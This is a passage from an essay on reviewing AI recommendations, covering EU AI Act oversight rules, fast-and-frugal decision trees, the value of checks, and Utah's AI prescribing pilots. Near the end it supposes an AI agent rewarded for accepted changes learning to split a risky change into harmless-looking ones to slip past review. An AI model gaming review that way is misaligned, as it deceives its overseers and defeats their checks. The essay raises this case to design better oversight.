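The bail study supports Green's doubts about individual oversight, although most of the judges in it erred by overriding too freely, not by approving everything. The hotline study, which concerns one of the tools whose policies Green examined, is evidence against those doubts. Workers there compensated for a fault that arose while the tool was in use, which an approval process before adoption could easily have missed. Institutional review and individual checks therefore catch different problems. The hotline result also fits Green's proposal, since it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies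 to produce.

His point about blame is harder to answer. The economist Albright found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, judges made 30–40% more lenient bail decisions in borderline cases, perhaps because the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Both groups of judges may have used the algorithm partly to protect themselves. An official who expects more blame for wrongly overriding a recommendation than for following a bad one has a reason to defer even when she has good private information.

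The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Under the same article, they should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act separately requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

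These duties will apply later than first planned. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as decisions about public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 gives the overseer the power to override, but it doesn't require anyone to show that her overrides improve decisions. A court that assigns judges at random could use its records to find out whether overrides help, as Angelova and colleagues did. An official reviewing the memo on village schools would have no such records, and the Act's list of high-risk uses probably doesn't cover her task.

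## Building and testing a simple rule for review

A hospital, a court or a software team sees enough similar AI recommendations to write a rule for reviewing them and test whether it works. One convenient form for the rule is a fast-and-frugal tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions. At each question before the last, one answer is an exit, meaning that it settles what to do, and the other leads to the next question. Both answers to the last question are exits, so a tree with three questions has four exits.

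### The coronary-care tree

The best-known example goes back to a 1997 study by Lee Green and David Mehr at a Michigan hospital. Doctors there had to decide whether patients with suspected heart trouble should go to the coronary care unit or to a regular bed, and they were sending about 90% of them to the unit. The tree has three questions:

1. Does the heart trace show changes in the ST segment, a section that can shift when the heart muscle lacks blood? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
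2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If not, the patient goes to a regular bed.
3. Does the patient have any of five other warning signs? If so, the patient goes to the unit, and otherwise to a regular bed.

The evidence for this tree is thin, although advocates of simple rules often cite it because it sorted patients better than the doctors had. The data came from one hospital and included few heart attacks, so they can't reliably show how many the tree would miss elsewhere. The tree also leaves out the blood tests for heart muscle damage that emergency doctors now rely on.

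### How the exits trade misses against false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, distinguishes two errors. For a reviewer, a miss is a wrong recommendation that her rule lets through, and a false alarm is a right one that it flags. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer applied the theory to fast-and-frugal trees in 2011 and found that the choice of exits mainly determines the balance between misses and false alarms. How well a tree separates wrong recommendations from right ones depends mostly on the cues.

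Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer checks each recommendation for three warning signs, one at a time. Each sign appears in 70% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones, independently of the others. At each of the first two checks, her rule can either flag the recommendation at once if the sign is present or clear it at once if the sign is absent. These two choices give four possible trees.

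| First question | Second question | The tree flags a recommendation with | Misses (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Best if a miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can flag | can flag | any of the signs | 3 | 439 | more than 18 |
| can flag | can clear | the first sign, or both others | 15 | 209 | 7 to 18 |
| can clear | can flag | the first sign and at least one other | 36 | 65 | 2 to 7 |
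| can clear | can clear | all three signs | 66 | 7 | less than 2 |

The most cautious tree misses only the wrong recommendations that show none of the signs, which is 0.3³ or 2.7% of them, but it flags almost half of the right ones. All four trees use the same information, and which is best depends on how much worse it is to miss a wrong recommendation than to flag a right one. Of any two trees, the one that flags at the first exit where they differ flags more recommendations overall. The coronary-care tree can flag at its first question and clear at its second, so it is fairly cautious.

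### Trees for predicting software defects

Chen, Fu and colleagues later used such trees to predict which classes (units of code) in ten Java systems would have defects (*Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, 2018). They described each class by about 20 measurements, such as its length and how many other classes it depends on. One of their trees for log4j, a logging tool, starts by labelling any class that depends on four or fewer others as free of defects.

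Each tree had four questions. A program worked through 16 patterns of exits, built a tree for each, and kept the one that did best on earlier releases of the system. The researchers then tested that tree on the next release, which is harder than testing on a random part of the same data because the software had changed in between. They scored it by its distance from a perfect result:

distance = √(((1 − share of defects found)² + (share of sound classes flagged)²) / 2)

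A tree that finds 80% of the defective classes and flags 30% of the sound ones scores about 0.25, while flagging everything scores 0.71. With few exceptions, the trees scored better than four standard statistical methods. In a second task, predicting how long developers would take to close an issue, the trees came first in 43 of 56 comparisons, including one tie for first.

The comparison favoured the trees in two ways. First, the program chose their questions and exits to do well on the same score that decided the comparison, whereas that score was used only in the final test of the other methods. Second, an earlier study had sorted 32 methods into four groups by performance, and Chen and colleagues drew one at random from each group, including the weakest, rather than using the four strongest methods available. The result is better evidence for their modest advice to compare any complex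 method with a simple one than for their claim that the trees beat the state of the art.

The share of a tree's alarms that are correct also depends on how common defects are in a project. In the test releases, between 2% and 99% of classes were defective. If a tree found 80% of the defective classes and flagged 30% of the sound ones in every release, only 5% of its alarms would be correct where 2% of classes were defective, and nearly all would be correct where 99% were.

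### An illustrative tree for a reviewer

The programmer at the online shop, who reviews changes proposed by an AI agent, could build her own tree. The tree below is an untested illustration.

She first needs questions that she can answer without relying on the agent's account of its work. One is how much harm an error could do, which she can judge before she knows whether the change is right. Another is whether the change passed an independent check, which has high cue validity because wrong answers seldom pass it. A third is whether the agent lacked a decisive fact, which would make the change a broken-leg case.

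Next she orders the questions. She puts the one about harm first because it takes seconds to answer and matters most. She puts the one about private information last because people find too many exceptions, and by then the tree has dealt with the dangerous and the faulty changes. Finally, she gives each exit an action.

| Question | Answer that ends the decision | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
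| Would an error be severe or irreversible? | yes | Escalate to a specialist | One person's mistake could do too much harm |
| Has an independent check passed? | no | Reject, and return the change to the agent | The change is probably faulty, but she may not know the right fix |
| Do I know a specific, decisive fact that the agent lacked? | yes | Override with my own version | The agent's answer can't reflect that fact |
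| Same question | no | Accept | An error is unlikely, and she could undo it |

Suppose the agent proposes four changes. The first alters how the shop stores card numbers, so she escalates it to a security engineer. The second re-sorts the product list but fails a colleague's test, so she sends it back. The third lists Saturday as the delivery day and passes its tests, but the courier told her this morning that it has stopped Saturday deliveries, so she changes the day to Monday. The fourth makes a button larger and passes its tests, and she accepts it because she knows of no reason not to.

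The override question must stay narrow, so that only a specific and decisive reason counts. "The courier has stopped Saturday deliveries" is such a reason, and a colleague could confirm it with a phone call. "The agent doesn't understand our customers" is too vague to settle whether to override.

In signal-detection terms, this is the most cautious kind of tree, because each of the first three exits in the table stops the agent's version from going ahead. It will miss few errors but delay many sound changes. It would also be useless to the clinician in the emergency department, who would escalate every scan at the first question because a missed bleed is always severe. She needs a first question that separates her cases, such as whether her reading disagrees with the tool's.

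### What a check is worth

Insisting on a check for every small change could take more time than the agent saves. A check is worthwhile if

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose 5% of an agent's changes to a company's billing software are wrong, a colleague's careful reading would catch 70% of those errors, and an uncaught error would cost $10,000. The reading is then worth 0.05 × 0.7 × $10,000 = $350. The company should pay for an hour of the colleague's time at $150 but not for a $2,000 audit. If no available check is worth its cost, the reviewer can skip that question.

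A check is worth less as models improve. If only 1% of the changes were wrong, the same reading would be worth $70. A check is also worth less after an earlier one. If the colleague never objects to a sound change, a change that passes his reading has a 1.6% chance of being wrong, so a second reading of the same quality would be worth about $109, or less if both readers tend to overlook the same faults.

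A team with a fixed number of hours can either read every change quickly or use a rule to pick out some changes for careful reading. Suppose that quick reading finds 40% of all faults, while the rule flags changes containing 60% of the faults and careful readers catch 70% of those. Careful reading then finds 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of all faults, barely more than quick reading. If the flagged changes contained less than about 57% of the faults, quick reading would find more. The rule might flag large changes and bug fixes, on which AI reviewers did worse in CRBugBench, but the team would have to measure what percentage of faults each method finds in its own work before preferring the rule.

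### How to test the rule

A team can first apply the tree to past recommendations whose outcomes it knows, and then to new ones without yet acting on the results. The team should compare the tree with the simplest alternatives, such as accepting every recommendation. A tree that does no better than those isn't worth using.

During the test, reviewers should write down their own answer before they see the model's. The team can then work out how often the reviewers and the model are each right alone, and how far their errors overlap.

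For every override, the log should record which fact the reviewer cited and, later, which answer was right. Where the break-even condition requires her to be right more than half the time, the log can be used to check whether she is. This takes patience, because seven correct overrides out of ten is weak evidence. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 17% of the time. Fifteen out of twenty would be much stronger evidence, since a coin would do that well only 2% of the time.

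The team also has to check a sample of the cases that the tree accepted, because otherwise it learns only about the errors that the tree caught. Suppose the tree accepts 700 recommendations in a month, and a specialist who examines a random 70 of them finds two errors. The best estimate is that there were about 20 errors among the 700.

Planted errors measure how often reviewers notice a fault that is known to be there. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that slip through before they do harm. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the model really makes, which the team can learn from the sample of accepted cases.

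The team has to repeat the test after each update of the model, because the new version may make fewer errors but make them in cases that nobody has learned to check.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only low-risk drugs that patients apply to the skin. Fixed rules block or escalate the case if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The office is more reluctant to test uses of AI in which a mistake could do serious or lasting damage, which is the principle behind the first question of the illustrative tree.

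Human review loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's announcement.

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
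| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A serious failure pauses the autonomous prescribing and brings back full review.

Suppose no errors appear. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. After 100 cases without an error, the state could therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. For *n* cases without an error, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is close to 3/*n*, so 500 cases would lower it to about 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% would still mean six wrong prescriptions in every thousand, which may be acceptable for a skin cream but would not be for a blood thinner.

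Meeting the pilot's threshold provides much less certainty than a record with no disagreements would. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the system would just meet the 95% requirement, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Agreement also doesn't prove that a prescription was right, especially if physicians see the system's choice before forming their own.

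These bounds assume that later cases come from the same model and the same kinds of patients as the ones counted. After an update, the count has to start again because the earlier cases came from a different system. If the state later admitted patients under 18, the results from adults would not show how well the system treats these younger patients.

A large total can also include too few cases from one group. Utah ran into this problem in an older pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The system could originally move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the revised agreement requires 250 for each group of medications. With no errors in 250 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%. If only ten of those cases involved one group of medications, the bound for that group would be 26%.

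The Doctronic pilot also shows that the agreement rate depends heavily on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. When a physician didn't approve a renewal, a second one reviewed it, and in 97% of all cases at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. Only the higher figure would meet the acne pilot's requirement. But the second review could only raise the rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved.

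Physicians also considered 31% of the system's escalations overly cautious, and a co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. If it does, the 91% figure will no longer describe the system in use. The acne pilot has stricter written rules for changing its safety protocol. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of AI Policy, 2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the protocol, and the agreement expires after 12 months unless the state extends it.

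The monthly sample in the last stage works well for estimating a steady error rate but is slower to reveal a new fault. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a new fault causes errors in ten of them. A random sample of 100 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. Reports of side effects may reveal the fault sooner, but only if it causes symptoms that patients notice and report.

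### Gaming, new failures and the choice of rule

Anyone who knows the questions in a fixed rule can try to arrange the right answers. For example, researchers designed a fast-and-frugal tree to help soldiers at checkpoints in Afghanistan distinguish civilians from suicide bombers, and an attacker who learned its questions could prepare for them. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) are sympathetic to simple rules, but they concede in *Ecological rationality and economics* that some are easy to exploit, giving the example of accepting default settings when the company that chose them profits from them.

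In the shop, an agent that developers reward for getting changes accepted could learn to split a risky change into several that look harmless. A patient in Utah could lie about being pregnant. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers who tried to misuse the renewal system found potential vulnerabilities, although the office thinks typical users are unlikely to be harmed.

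As part of the remedy, the agent should not answer the questions about its own work. Random checks of accepted cases also help, because nobody can predict which cases they will cover. Incentives matter too, and Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

A fixed rule can also miss kinds of failure that emerge after it is written. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos warn that rules suited to one environment will "overstay their welcome" when it changes. Giving recent cases more weight makes a change easier to spot but raises more false alarms. Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 2% to 8%. After another 100 cases, a log of the last 1,000 will show an error rate of about 2.6%, which hardly looks unusual, while a log of the last 100 will show about 8%. But even if the rate stays at 2%, about one in 20 batches of 100 will contain five or more errors by chance.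 A team could keep both logs and treat a jump in the short one as a reason to check more cases, but not yet as a reason to rewrite the rule.

The hardest objection is that the research doesn't establish how a reviewer should choose a rule. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos list this as an open question and consider the understanding of how people match rules to situations far from satisfactory. A reviewer with three questions can put them in six orders, each with four patterns of exits, for a total of 24 possible trees. If she has seen only six errors, some of these trees will fit them perfectly by luck, and picking the best one would be the same overfitting that made regression perform worse than take-the-best.

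With so few errors, she does better to choose the questions and exits for stated reasons, as in the illustrative tree, and to keep them until she has enough outcomes to justify a change. Once she has hundreds of known errors, a statistical model may well sort the cases more accurately than any tree. She might still prefer the tree because she can apply it in seconds and a colleague can see which answer led to the decision, but she should then check how much accuracy she loses by using it.
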